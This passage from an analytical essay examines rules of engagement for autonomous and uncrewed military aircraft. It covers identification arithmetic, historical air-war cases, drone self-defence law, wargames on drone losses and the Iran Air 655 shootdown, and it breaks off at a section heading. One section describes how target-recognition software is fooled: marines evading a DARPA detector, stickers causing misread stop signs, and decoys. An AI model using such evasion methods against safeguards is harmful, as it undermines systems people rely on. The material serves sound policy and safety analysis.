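Shared errors similarly weaken the second check. Two cameras looking through the same smoke can both mistake a bus for a launcher. The last column of the table assumes that half of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that always produces a false alarm in the second sensor too.

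| Share of contacts that are hostile | One sensor | Two independent sensors | Two sensors that share half their false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71% | 99% | 82% |
| 20% | 92% | 99.8% | 96% |
| 50% | 98% | 99.96% | 99% |

In the first row, if the two sensors shared even a tenth of their false alarms, the figure would fall from 99% to about 95%. A rule that requires "two sensors" without requiring them to work differently may therefore improve identification very little. Air forces faced both problems, too many friendly contacts and too few independent checks, decades before anyone proposed letting software fire.

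### Vietnam: missiles that outranged the eye

American F-4 fighters over North Vietnam carried the Sparrow, a radar-guided missile that could hit aircraft more than ten miles away. A pilot searching the sky is unlikely to notice an approaching fighter until it is within two or three nautical miles, according to *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat*, a history of aerial victories published by CSBA, a Washington defence research institute. The missile could therefore hit aircraft that the crew could not see, let alone recognise.

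Each American aircraft carried a transponder so that it could be identified electronically. The transponder answered a coded radar signal with a coded reply. A correct reply proved that the aircraft was friendly, but a missing reply was weak evidence that it was hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, battle damage or the wrong code would also fail to reply. On a typical day a few North Vietnamese MiGs might be in the air among hundreds of American aircraft, so CSBA concludes that an aircraft that did not reply was quite likely to be American.

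Crews mostly went back to identifying targets by eye. *Against the MiGs in Vietnam* lists visual identification as a requirement of US policy, while CSBA says it was required at some times and places and reinforced a reluctance the crews already felt. In *Promise and Reality*, a critical study written at the US Air War College, Higby (2005) counts 597 radar-guided missiles fired by American aircraft in the two main phases of the air war. Only 61 were fired from beyond visual range, and they brought down two aircraft. The rules do not fully explain the poor results, since only about one in ten of the missiles fired at closer range hit anything.

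By 1972 a handful of F-4s carried a device called Combat Tree, which triggered the transponders that MiGs used to show their own controllers where they were. It could identify a MiG up to 60 nautical miles away, three times as far as the F-4's radar could detect one. A reply in the enemy's code was strong evidence that an aircraft was hostile, because American aircraft did not send that code, whereas the lack of a friendly reply is only weak evidence. Crews with Combat Tree could fire beyond visual range, provided they were also certain that no friendly aircraft were in front of them.

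That second condition was hard to meet because Air Force and Navy fighters flew in from different directions on different radio frequencies, and groups lost each other in bad weather. On 29 July 1972 an F-4 with Combat Tree, call sign Cadillac 1, fired two missiles at an aircraft its crew never saw. Another F-4, Trigger 4, went down in the same battle, and some pilots suspected for years that Cadillac 1 had hit it.

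The Air Force eventually ordered an inquiry. *The Shootdown of Trigger 4* (Harmer and Anderegg, 2001) describes how the inquiry team contacted 27 people, synchronised five cockpit tapes and rebuilt the fight on a computer. Harmer and Anderegg concluded that Cadillac 1 had destroyed a MiG, as two of its wingmen had seen, and that another MiG had shot down Trigger 4. It took almost 29 years to settle whether one long-range shot had hit the right aircraft.

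If a rule requires two sources to identify a target, the second source is a check only if it describes the same aircraft as the first. In the reconstruction, Cadillac 1 lost radar contact with the group of MiGs it was chasing and, while searching for them, locked on to a different group without realising it. The crew then asked a controller on a US Navy ship whether their target was hostile, and the controller confirmed that it was. The mix-up did no harm because both groups were MiGs.

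### The 1991 Gulf War: two sources or a call from AWACS

The numbers were even more lopsided over Iraq. On the first day of the air campaign, the US-led coalition flew more than 1,300 combat missions into Iraqi airspace, while Iraq flew just over 100 fighter sorties. If transponders worked 95% of the time, as CSBA assumes, about 75 coalition aircraft would have failed to reply that day, and the probability that an aircraft that didn't reply was Iraqi would have been a little under 60%. By the fourth day, Iraq managed only 25 fighter sorties, while about 40 coalition aircraft would have failed to reply, so the probability would have fallen below 40%. A rule that allowed pilots to fire at aircraft that didn't reply would therefore have become much more dangerous by the fourth day, even though the equipment was no worse.

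The coalition's rules required a fighter pilot to have two independent indications that a contact was hostile before firing beyond visual range, unless the crew of an AWACS radar aircraft had declared the contact hostile. AWACS crews had evidence that did not depend on transponders. They could watch aircraft take off from about three-quarters of Iraq's airbases, and an aircraft that has just left an Iraqi runway is almost certainly Iraqi.

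Among the fighters, only the Air Force's F-15C could supply both indications by itself. It could interrogate transponders, and its radar could recognise some types of aircraft by the rotating blades inside their engines. The Navy's F-14 could interrogate transponders but lacked electronic recognition, while its F/A-18 had electronic recognition but could not interrogate transponders. Defense Media Network also reports that neither Navy fighter could meet the identification rule alone.

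The Navy wanted a looser rule, partly so that its F-14s could use the long-range Phoenix missile. At sea, its pilots were used to engaging anything that entered the fleet's battle space and did not identify itself as friendly. That was reasonable under the formula, because a bomber that got through might sink a carrier, which made M enormous, and few friendly aircraft would approach the fleet unannounced. Over Iraq, there were many friendly aircraft and the Iraqi air force posed little threat, so General Charles Horner, the air commander, decided that the risk of a looser rule outweighed the benefit. He was also unwilling to let Navy fighters rely on AWACS alone, because it could misplace an aircraft by five or six miles, enough to label the wrong one hostile.

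Horner agreed to let F-14s fire at long range in areas known to contain no allied aircraft, which is the same remedy as choosing an area with a high share of hostile contacts. But his staff feared shooting down their own side, and they wrote the special instructions in a way that kept the concession from taking effect. A disputed report from the first night that an F-14 had hit a Navy bomber hardened their view, though the Navy's own reconstruction found that it had not. The drawbacks of the strict rule are hard to measure, but the Navy's commander, Vice Admiral Stanley Arthur, thought the Phoenix might have caught more of the Iraqi aircraft that later fled to Iran.

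The number of long-range kills the rules permitted is also uncertain. CSBA counts 16 among the 33 engagements in which coalition aircraft shot down Iraqi fixed-wing aircraft. Higby finds the official survey's wording ambiguous and regards only five as certain, which is still more than in the whole Vietnam War. Defense Media Network reports that few of the F-15s' kills relied on their own identification equipment at long range. This fits CSBA's finding that AWACS was the first to supply target information and identification in 27 of the 33. CSBA found no case of coalition fighters shooting down a friendly aircraft.

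Better equipment led to wider permission to fire in 1972 and 1991. Higby thinks AWACS and radar recognition together gave commanders enough confidence to allow F-15Cs to shoot. The commanders kept their demanding standard of certainty, but some aircraft could now meet it at longer range. The kill figures are a poor measure of the rules alone, because they also reflect more reliable missiles and Iraqi pilots' failure to take evasive action once a radar had locked on to them.

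In 1991 the F-15C had a permission that the F-14 lacked, because only the F-15C could produce two independent identifications of a target. Both aircraft had pilots, and the F-14 had been in service for well over a decade. This is a useful precedent for Lazarski's plan to relax the ROE as unmanned aircraft mature. An autonomous aircraft's permissions could also depend on its ability to produce two independent identifications, in which case years of uneventful flying would not be enough to justify relaxing its ROE.

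### Flying lower to see better

Crews can also improve their evidence by getting closer, at greater risk to themselves. Over Kosovo in 1999, NATO's ROE kept crews above 15,000 feet, out of reach of enemy fire. Klein, citing a 2001 article by Philip Meilinger, reports complaints that crews often did not drop their bombs because they could not positively identify a target. In one case, they attacked a column that they took for enemy troops but that contained refugees, many of whom died. The altitude limit thus contributed to both kinds of error. Critics speculated that crews flying lower might have recognised the column, but nobody can be sure.

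Klein drew on this case when he recommended flying unmanned aircraft lower than crewed ones. An aircraft that descends from 15,000 to 5,000 feet above its target is at a third of the distance, so the target covers nine times as many pixels with the same lens. A longer lens gives the same detail from higher up but shows a smaller patch of ground, so the operator may see the lorry clearly and miss the people walking behind it.

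He attaches several conditions. The aircraft must be able to identify targets about as well as a crewed one, since a poor camera wastes the advantage. Planners should also consider how easily the enemy could shoot the aircraft down and might recover its weapons and equipment, and whether the mission can afford to lose it. These conditions matter especially for a large, expensive aircraft, which a commander may protect almost as carefully as if it had a pilot. Coalition crews in 1991 had good reason to stay mostly above 10,000 feet, where most Iraqi guns and heat-seeking missiles couldn't reach them.

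It would therefore be better to let the aircraft search from a safe height, and to require it to descend or hold fire when the identification falls short of the threshold, than to set a fixed altitude. The commander could then decide for each mission how much risk to the aircraft to accept for a clearer picture. A clearer picture helps software, however, only if it has been trained to recognize what the picture shows.

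### How reliably software recognises targets

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article defending autonomous weapons, argues that telling lawful targets from unlawful ones is often a fairly simple matter of recognising objects. In a war between regular armies, a tank or fighter jet is usually a lawful target whatever its crew is doing. The article acknowledges that an anti-tank weapon may attack heavy construction vehicles by mistake, but argues that such failures are predictable if the weapon is reliable. Whether its use is lawful then depends on where the commander sends it, how many civilians are likely to be there and what other weapons are available.

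This is a sound reason to judge each use instead of the weapon in general, and it agrees with the arithmetic about areas. But the argument depends on reliability and includes no test results to establish it. Mistakes are predictable only if the tests resembled the battlefield. Armed forces publish little about how often their recognition software fails, and much of the public evidence comes from a few disclosed trials and civilian research on similar programs.

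In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental program trained to find a single surface-to-surface missile in images taken at a slant. When the Air Force gave it images of several missiles, taken by a different sensor from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time, although its own confidence estimate was 90%. Simpson blamed the training data, which did not cover the new angle.

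A threshold of certainty is useful only if the aircraft compares it with the share of identifications that prove correct in conditions like those of the mission. A program's confidence score may be quite different from that share. Drafters could require the threshold to refer to measured error rates, and could withdraw permission to engage when testers have not tried the terrain, sensor or viewing angle involved. The number of tests needed to establish those rates is a separate question.

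Deliberate deception is harder to test for, because an enemy will look for whatever the testers overlooked. The defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a DARPA project in which engineers trained a system to detect people by watching US marines walk about for several days. Eight marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted across the open ground, two crept up under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The pair under the box were giggling, which a human sentry would have noticed at once. Civilian researchers led by Kevin Eykholt showed in 2018 that a few black and white stickers could make a program misread a stop sign in 85% of the video frames filmed from a moving car.

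Recognition software has improved a great deal since those experiments, so their failure rates are little guide to a weapon built today. The experiments are better evidence of how such programs fail. The marines had hidden themselves, which would lead a weapon to miss a target. The stickers made the program detect something that was not there, which is a more dangerous error if the object is civilian.

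Decoys fool both people and machines. Suppose that, among the 10,000 contacts in the earlier example, the enemy places 500 decoy radars beside the 500 real ones, and the decoys pass both sensors as often as the real ones do. The aircraft would then flag about 451 radars, 451 decoys and four other objects. The probability that a flagged contact is a real radar would drop to 50%, so a 95% threshold would forbid every attack. Yet if the aircraft attacked every flagged contact, fewer than one attack in 200 would hit anything except a radar or a decoy. Destroying a decoy wastes a missile and may harm nobody, so W is small for that error and very large for hitting a bus. A drafter who expects decoys would do better to set a high threshold for the claim that the object is not civilian, and a lower one for the claim that it is a working radar.

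The second sensor remains the best protection if it detects something physically different. The same cardboard box may fool two programs trained on the same photographs. It is less likely that a decoy will fool both a camera and a receiver that detects radar signals, although one containing a transmitter could. The Gulf War commanders wanted their two indications to be based on different physics for much the same reason.

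AI pilots will soon need such rules in the air as well. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range and combat beyond visual range is the next step. At 40 miles, with friendly fighters and perhaps an airliner on the same radar screen, the AI must also identify its opponent, which it did not have to do in DARPA's dogfights.

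## Whether an aircraft without a crew may defend itself

Rules on identification apply when a crew is looking for a target, but a crew may also fire in self-defence, for example at an air-defence radar that has locked on to the aircraft. In *Drones and the Standing Rules of Engagement Regarding Self-Defense*, a short piece for the legal site Lawfare, Lin (2016) asks whether the operator of an armed drone would have the same authority. Lin says only that the answer must depend on circumstances and that somebody will have to interpret or rewrite the ROE as drones spread.

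Most rules of engagement written for crewed aircraft need only a change of wording to suit drones. Self-defence is harder, because the permission seems to rest on the danger to the people on board. In peacetime, an operator who attacks a radar site to protect a drone would be killing the radar's crew to save a machine, and that crew may belong to a country that has attacked nobody.

### Klein's missing "self"

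Klein argued that the operator of an unmanned aircraft has no authority to defend it under unit self-defence, though he admitted that the point was open to debate. He read the "self" in unit self-defence as one or more people, never property, and applied this to two cases. In the first, an unknown missile radar tracks an aircraft in peacetime. A crew may attack the site before it fires, because tracking shows hostile intent. In the second, the crew's first warning is a missile climbing towards them, and they may attack the battery because it has committed a hostile act. The operator of an unmanned aircraft could not attack in either case, because the missile would not threaten anyone.

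The argument applies even when a missile is already climbing toward the aircraft. Nobody could doubt the intentions of the battery that fired it, so better sensors or software would not change the conclusion. Lazarski's plan to relax the ROE as the aircraft mature would not change it either, because a perfectly reliable aircraft would still have no one on board.

The gap is narrower in practice. A drone may attack the batteries of a declared hostile force without relying on self-defence. The standing rules also extend unit self-defence to other US forces in the vicinity, so a drone flying ahead of a crewed aircraft could attack a radar that threatened the crew. Klein's reading matters most for a drone flying alone in peacetime or in a crisis, such as one on surveillance along a tense border.

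Klein proposed that commanders restore the authority by designation. Supplemental rules can list "mission essential equipment", which is property so important to an operation that units may use force to protect it. Klein wanted unmanned combat aircraft on that list until factories could mass-produce them. A listed aircraft could then defend itself, and friendly forces could fight to save it. He proposed "national asset" status for an aircraft with strategic value, such as one able to attack and collect signals for long periods in any weather. Defending it would then fall under national self-defence. He conceded that this might seem implausible for the drones of his time.

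The national-asset route is slow and carries more political weight. Corn (2016) points out in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* that the standing rules let only certain commanders exercise national self-defence, under delegated authority. States must also report such acts to the UN Security Council. An operator with ten seconds before a missile arrives could not use this route unless somebody had delegated the power beforehand. The mission-essential designation is much more practical because a theatre commander can grant it for one operation and withdraw it afterwards.

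Its weakness is that an air force could call every aircraft essential and so give all of them the right that Klein says they lack. His test of mass production is a sensible limit, which would exclude small drones made by the thousand but not a large surveillance aircraft.

The treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, similarly excludes liability in war crimes cases for someone who reasonably defends property "essential for accomplishing a military mission" against imminent and unlawful force. This is a defence at trial and does not authorise anyone to fire, but it shows that many states accept the use of force to protect some military property.

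### The reading that covers the aircraft itself

The wording of the US rules gives Klein's opponents a good argument. In *The Basis of Unit Self-Defense and Implications for the Use of Force*, Trumbull, a State Department lawyer writing in a private capacity, quotes the definition in the 2000 standing rules, which covers defending "a particular US force element, including individual personnel thereof". If the element includes its personnel, it presumably also includes other things, such as its aircraft. Trumbull also cites Boddens Hosang's view that a unit can be a platoon, a ship, an aircraft or a whole task force. A drone, its control station and its operators could make up such a unit, and a missile fired at the drone would be an attack on part of it. However, the definition dates from before any Predator had fired a missile, and its drafters had little reason to consider an armed aircraft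 with nobody in it.

Lawyers also disagree about where the right of unit self-defence comes from, and this affects how much the missing crew matters. Boddens Hosang and the Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein derive it from a state's right to defend itself. On their view, the state is under attack whether or not anyone was on board. Trumbull considers it a separate right under customary international law and compares it with an individual's right to self-defence, which leaves more room for Klein's view.

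Henderson and Cavanagh, two Australian air force officers, argue in *Unit Self-Defence* that unit self-defence is a label in the ROE rather than a legal right. The label covers three things: a limited share of the state's right, which the government delegates to commanders; a reminder that criminal law lets people defend themselves and others; and an order to use force when certain triggers occur. When an aircraft has no crew, the criminal-law element no longer applies, because no person needs defending, but the delegated power and the order remain. This account is the most useful for a drafter because the question becomes how much of its own right the government should delegate, rather than what "self" means.

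Corn, a US Army lawyer, likewise rejects the idea that troops keep a personal right of self-preservation during military operations. They use force as agents of the state, so the aircraft's lack of a "self" would not decide whether it may be defended. But Corn would base the rules for individuals and small units on the domestic and human rights law that governs state agents, which generally reserves deadly force for protecting life. He makes an exception for Navy ships because an attack on one can reasonably be considered an attack on the nation, given what a ship is, where it operates and how much force it takes to damage one. A large drone over international waters resembles a ship in some of these respects, but a hand-launched drone does not.

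Under the US standing rules, unit self-defence is an obligation as well as a right, and supplemental measures cannot remove the right. If the right covers an aircraft without a crew, as the broad reading holds, a headquarters could not order operators to lose a Predator rather than kill a foreign radar crew. Under Klein's reading, the operator starts with no authority to defend the aircraft, and the government adds as much as it wants. Klein's is the weaker interpretation of the text, but it is a better starting point for drafting rules.

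Allowing uncrewed aircraft to defend themselves could also stretch a right that has already grown. Gaston (2019), in *War Powers far from a Hot Battlefield*, finds that reliance on individual and unit self-defence has expanded significantly since 2001, from answering ambiguous threats in Iraq and Afghanistan to justifying drone strikes. If a drone's own safety also counted as grounds for self-defence, sending one close to a hostile radar could create a reason to attack the radar.

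DeSon treats "robot self-defense" separately from targeting, and considers air-to-air and air-to-ground engagements separately. He also lists a fundamental change in the law on the use of force among the dangers of replacing human pilots. Separating the two kinds of engagement makes sense because jamming, decoying or shooting down an incoming missile kills nobody, while attacking the battery that launched it may kill its crew and means striking a country's territory. A drafter could let every unmanned aircraft defend itself against the missile, but require a designation or a person's approval before it attacks the launcher. The US directive similarly exempts weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles only when they are used against equipment.

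### Why Leys would have machines absorb the first blow

A government that lets autonomous aircraft defend themselves must also decide whether they may fire first. Leys's 2020 note in the Yale Journal of International Law, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, considers this question for a crisis, when tension is high but neither side has attacked. Leys accepts that a state may strike first, but only if the need is immediate and overwhelming and leaves no time to deliberate. He thinks autonomous weapons could misjudge whether a situation meets this standard in several ways.

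One risk is a false alarm. According to Leys, a US warning system in the 1950s mistook a flock of geese for a Soviet missile launch, and somebody in the chain of command had the sense not to respond. When software reacts in seconds, nobody may have time to catch such a mistake.

An enemy or a third party could also cause the false alarm deliberately. Leys imagines militants in Gaza placing a targeting radar on a school roof to provoke an Israeli Harpy, a drone that finds radars by their emissions and dives into them. The Harpy would strike first, destroying itself and its record of what it had detected. Israel would then have to prove that it had acted in self-defence without much of the evidence.

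The third danger arises when two sets of software react to each other. Leys gives two commercial examples. In 2010 competing trading programs helped wipe about 10% off the Dow Jones index in minutes, and two pricing programs on Amazon bid up a textbook about flies to $23.7 million. In a military version, two drones on either side of a border might each have instructions to turn on their targeting radar if the other does, and to fire if the other's radar stays on for five seconds. Each rule is defensible by itself, but together they could turn one stray signal into an exchange of missiles.

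A state would have no legal excuse for a mistake of this kind, even if its software had registered an attack, because the International Court of Justice has held that the necessity of self-defence is "strict and objective". Leys also doubts that an attack on a machine justifies as much force as an attack on people, since self-defence must be proportionate. He acknowledges that under the Tallinn Manual, an expert text on cyber operations, an attack on property alone may count as an armed attack, and he does not claim to settle the matter. His doubt resembles Klein's, but it concerns when a state may go to war rather than what a unit may do.

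His main proposal is that autonomous weapons operating in swarms should have to take the first hit in a crisis before firing back, unless the attack threatens human life. In his example, a missile radar locks on to a swarm patrolling a disputed border, and the software calculates that the missile will destroy 5–10% of the aircraft. The swarm may try to evade the missile, but may not attack it or its launcher until the missile has exploded. By then any false alarm will usually be apparent, the damage will be known, and people will have had a little more time to intervene.

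Two further proposals deal with lost communications and missing evidence:

- An "auto-off" timer would return a weapon to a defensive setting if its commanders did not confirm within a set time that hostilities were still going on. Leys suggests 72 hours for an autonomous submarine. The weapon could then fire only against an immediate threat, which guards against its fighting on after a ceasefire.
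- An "orange box" rule, named after the colour of aircraft flight recorders, would make a weapon save and transmit the data behind a decision to fire in anticipatory self-defence before it fired.

Leys expects the transmission to be fairly straightforward for networked swarms. It would be much harder for an aircraft whose link an enemy was jamming. A drafter would have to choose between letting that aircraft fire without sending its data and forbidding it to fire at all.

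### What the restraint costs

Leys thinks absorbing the first blow would reduce fighting power only marginally, and he is probably right about a large swarm of cheap aircraft. If 100 drones cost $50,000 each, an invented but plausible price, losing a tenth of them costs $500,000. A Global Hawk, the large surveillance drone that Iran shot down in 2019, costs about $130 million and usually flies alone. Losing it to a first blow would cost 260 times as much and leave no aircraft to respond. Leys does not ask for this, because he confines the rule to swarms, but his proposal therefore leaves out most of the large unmanned aircraft that have featured in real crises.

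The exception for human life is necessary but hard to program. Suppose a battery's radar tracks a drone flying ten miles ahead of two helicopters. The battery may be about to fire at the drone, or it may be waiting for the helicopters. Software would have to judge which, and the need to interpret intent is also what makes self-defence hard to code.

Losing a drone can also endanger people who are nowhere near the missile's path. If a drone watching the road ahead of a patrol is shot down, the patrol may be ambushed an hour later. A drafter who counts such indirect danger as a threat to life would let almost any drone fire first, because most military drones protect somebody. If the exception covers only direct danger, the drone's restraint leaves the patrol at greater risk. One compromise is to let a commander designate particular flights as protecting people, much as Klein would designate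 equipment, and to keep the first-blow rule for the rest.

A rival that knows about a rule of restraint can also infer that firing first at a drone is fairly safe. Three incidents give some idea of how governments respond when a rival does so.

### Three lost aircraft

On 23 December 2002, Iraqi jets entered the no-fly zone that American and British aircraft were enforcing over southern Iraq, and a MiG-25 attacked a Predator that was flying reconnaissance and armed with Stinger missiles. CBS News' *Iraqi Jet, U.S. Spy-Plane Dogfight* describes video in which the MiG fires first, the Predator fires back and the missiles' trails pass each other before one missile falls short. Guinness World Records' *First aerial battle involving an unmanned aerial vehicle* adds that the MiG's missile diverted the Stinger. The MiG then shot down the Predator, which flew at less than 100 miles an hour and had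 shorter-range missiles.

An operator on the ground had therefore fired at a piloted aircraft when only a drone was in immediate danger. The incident may not be a precedent against Klein, though it looks like one. An American fighter had shot down an Iraqi MiG in 1992 for entering the same zone, so the operator may have had authority to fire without relying on self-defence.

American officials played down the loss of the Predator. General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it "a lucky shot", according to PBS's *U.S. Plane Shot Down Over Iraq* (2002), which put the aircraft's cost at $3.7 million. *Iraqi Plane Shoots Down American Predator Unmanned Aircraft* (Rhem, 2002) reports that Donald Rumsfeld did not see the shootdown as an escalation, because Iraq had been trying for many months to shoot down American aircraft, crewed and uncrewed.

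The loss of the Global Hawk came much closer to causing a war. On 20 June 2019 an Iranian missile destroyed the unarmed US Navy aircraft near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said it had entered Iranian airspace, which the United States denied. President Trump approved strikes on Iran but then called them off, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead. He said he had learned that the strikes might kill about 150 people, and that this would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) quotes his remark that "We had nobody in the drone" and that a crew would have made a big difference.

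The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) says that a broader war was prevented because the aircraft was a drone. That is probably right about the final decision, but the US government still prepared strikes that could have killed many people. The lack of a crew may also have made Iran more willing to fire. An Iranian commander said that a US patrol aircraft with 35 people on board had been flying nearby, and that his forces had chosen not to shoot at it.

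On 14 March 2023 two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted a US Reaper drone over the Black Sea. The US military said the jets repeatedly dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it until one struck its propeller, and the operators had to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and blamed the drone's sharp manoeuvring. American video supports the US account better than the Russian one. It shows a jet releasing fuel as it passes and, later, a damaged propeller blade, though the picture cut out at the moment of the reported collision.

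This is the hardest of the three incidents for any rule on self-defence. The Russian pilots did not fire, and might have been trying only to drive the Reaper away. Shooting at them would have meant killing two people, and perhaps starting a fight between nuclear powers, over an aircraft worth about $30 million. The United States protested, its defence secretary called his Russian counterpart, and drone flights over the Black Sea resumed.

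### Lin-Greenberg's wargames

In all three incidents the government that lost a drone did not retaliate militarily, but nobody can know what it would have done if a crew had died. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, designed wargames to compare responses to the loss of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams, each acting as a planning cell at a US air operations centre. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died. Everything else was identical, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

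| | Predator lost (4 teams) | Crewed MC-12 lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a military recovery operation | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Chose only non-violent responses, such as protests or a show of force | 4 | 0 |

If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to choose strikes anyway, there was a 1 in 35 chance that they would be exactly the three MC-12 teams. That is suggestive for such a small experiment, though Lin-Greenberg relies more on what the players said. One drone team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator", and players joked about sending Katunia a bill. The teams that had lost a crew talked about retaliation and never leaving the dead behind. Still, the drone teams worried more about looking weak than he had expected. One of them planned to escort later drones with fighters and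 threatened strikes if Katunia attacked again.

The games could not show whether the players were reacting to the deaths or to the presence of a crew. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 US officers about a similar scenario, also varying whether the pilot died, was captured or was rescued. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average they chose stronger responses for the crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

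Both experiments used American military personnel, but elected politicians, who have voters to consider, usually make the final decision. Nobody in a wargame faces real consequences. The scenario also involved only one loss, and Lin-Greenberg expects that repeated attacks could provoke a stronger response, especially from a country with few drones. His result fits two incidents from 2015. Russia publicly ignored it when Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October, but bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month.

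The 2019 crisis fits this pattern less closely. None of the drone teams chose strikes, but Trump approved them before changing his mind. Price may explain part of the difference, since a Predator costs a small fraction of what a Global Hawk does. The players called the Predator "mostly disposable", and one suggested that Katunia was helping the Air Force to retire old ones.

Restraint after a loss also makes the next attack more tempting. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders who expect no retaliation may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones. In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), he concludes that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. Boston University's account of his talk on the book, also titled *The Remote Revolution*, describes the increase in conflict as a moral hazard, because leaders send forces into confrontations more readily when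 they risk no one's life. Leys's rule and Klein's reading share this drawback, since both make attacking a drone safer for the attacker.

Since then, the Houthi movement in Yemen has shot down drones repeatedly, which did not happen in the wargames. It shot down a Reaper off the Yemeni coast in November 2023, and the United States did not bomb Yemen in response. American and British strikes began in January 2024, after the Houthis had attacked merchant ships and fired on crewed warships. In March and April 2025 the Houthis shot down seven Reapers in about six weeks, at a cost of more than $200 million. The United States was already bombing them over the attacks on shipping, so it is impossible to tell from this episode whether the drone losses alone would have caused an escalation. The losses made it harder for American forces to find targets, and in May Washington agreed to a truce.

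## How commanders have used automated weapons

Commanders have been most willing to let software fire when a missile is heading for a crewed ship or a base, because people are in danger and may have less than a minute to react. American forces have done this for about forty years with two defensive systems, the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot. Crews using them have stopped enemy missiles, but have also shot down aircraft that threatened nobody. There is much less evidence on weapons that go out and search for targets, partly because commanders kept several of them out of combat.

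### What Aegis and Patriot can do without a person

Aegis connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles. Patriot does the same on land for a battery of mobile launchers. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a Georgetown University study of why people trust machines too much, compares the two systems' settings, which are nearly the same.

| Task | Aegis setting | Patriot setting | What the crew does |
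|---|---|---|---|
| Identify by hand | Manual identification | Manual identification | Judges each contact by its position, speed, transponder replies and electronic emissions |
| Identify automatically | Identification doctrines | Automatic identification | Works from the label that the software assigns |
| Pick out threats | Auto SM | Semi-automatic engagement | Decides whether to fire |
| Fire | Auto-Special | Automatic engagement | Can halt an engagement |

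The bottom row describes command by negation. An Aegis "doctrine" is a set of conditions that the crew switches on beforehand, so a captain who activates Auto-Special does much the same as the commander who activates the hypothetical rule for Zone K.

The Navy and the Army used similar automated weapons differently. In the Navy, several sailors help to identify a contact even when the software could do it alone. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, because a ballistic missile leaves so little time to decide.

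In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned crews that their equipment for reading transponders might be faulty and told them to send aircraft to look at a contact that did not reply. If time was short, they had to assume the contact was an enemy. Like the looser rule that Navy pilots wanted in 1991, this default suits the open ocean better than the sky near an airline route or the ship's own carrier.

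### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The rules of engagement in the Gulf had become more permissive the year before, after an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate Stark with missiles. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the revised rules made clear that captains who saw hostile intent did not have to wait for the other side to shoot. Regional task force directives also required ships to label all contacts from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

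The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and fighters, and flew towards the ship. The decision to fire came seven minutes and five seconds after the ship first detected the aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes.

An operator who interrogated the aircraft's transponder received a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner was not sending that code. The operator had to move his equipment's listening area by hand and had set it over the airfield, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14, and the crew entered that label into the system. One officer suggested the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the label.

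Another sailor then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and gaining speed, although his display would have shown it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed the report on without checking his own display. Medical experts thought stress and the expectation of an attack had led the sailor to misread the figures.

Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited because the aircraft was emitting no radar signals that would confirm an attack. It did not answer the ship's warnings, and he fired when it was about ten miles away. The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the reports were decisive. Both thought Rogers had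 made the right decision given the information he had.

Aegis measured the altitude accurately. CSET writes that it also identified the aircraft as civilian, but Crowe noted that Aegis had never been advertised as able to distinguish types of aircraft, and that this remained a matter for human judgment. People, not the software, therefore selected the airliner as a target after misreading the system's output, and a rule requiring a human decision to fire would not have changed the outcome.

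*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, puts more of the blame on the design of Aegis. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer, RCA, had pressed for an indicator to show whether a contact was climbing or descending. Without it, sailors in combat had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. Aegis may also have reassigned the airliner's track number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. If so, anyone who asked about the old number would have been told about an aircraft that really was descending. The official report doesn't mention RCA, though it mentions Rogers more than 70 times.

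These explanations are compatible. Crowe himself recommended displaying "ascending" or "descending" on the ship's large screens and having a senior officer confirm any report that changed the crew's understanding of the situation just as the captain was about to fire. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Navy would also give Aegis operators psychological tests, and that nobody would face discipline.

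Crist also said he would have the "unknown assumed enemy" guidance corrected, the change closest to the ROE. Crews normally need evidence to attack an aircraft, but under this guidance they needed evidence to spare one coming from Iran. The Vincennes crew had such evidence on their screens, but only minutes to find it during a gun battle.

### Patriot in Iraq

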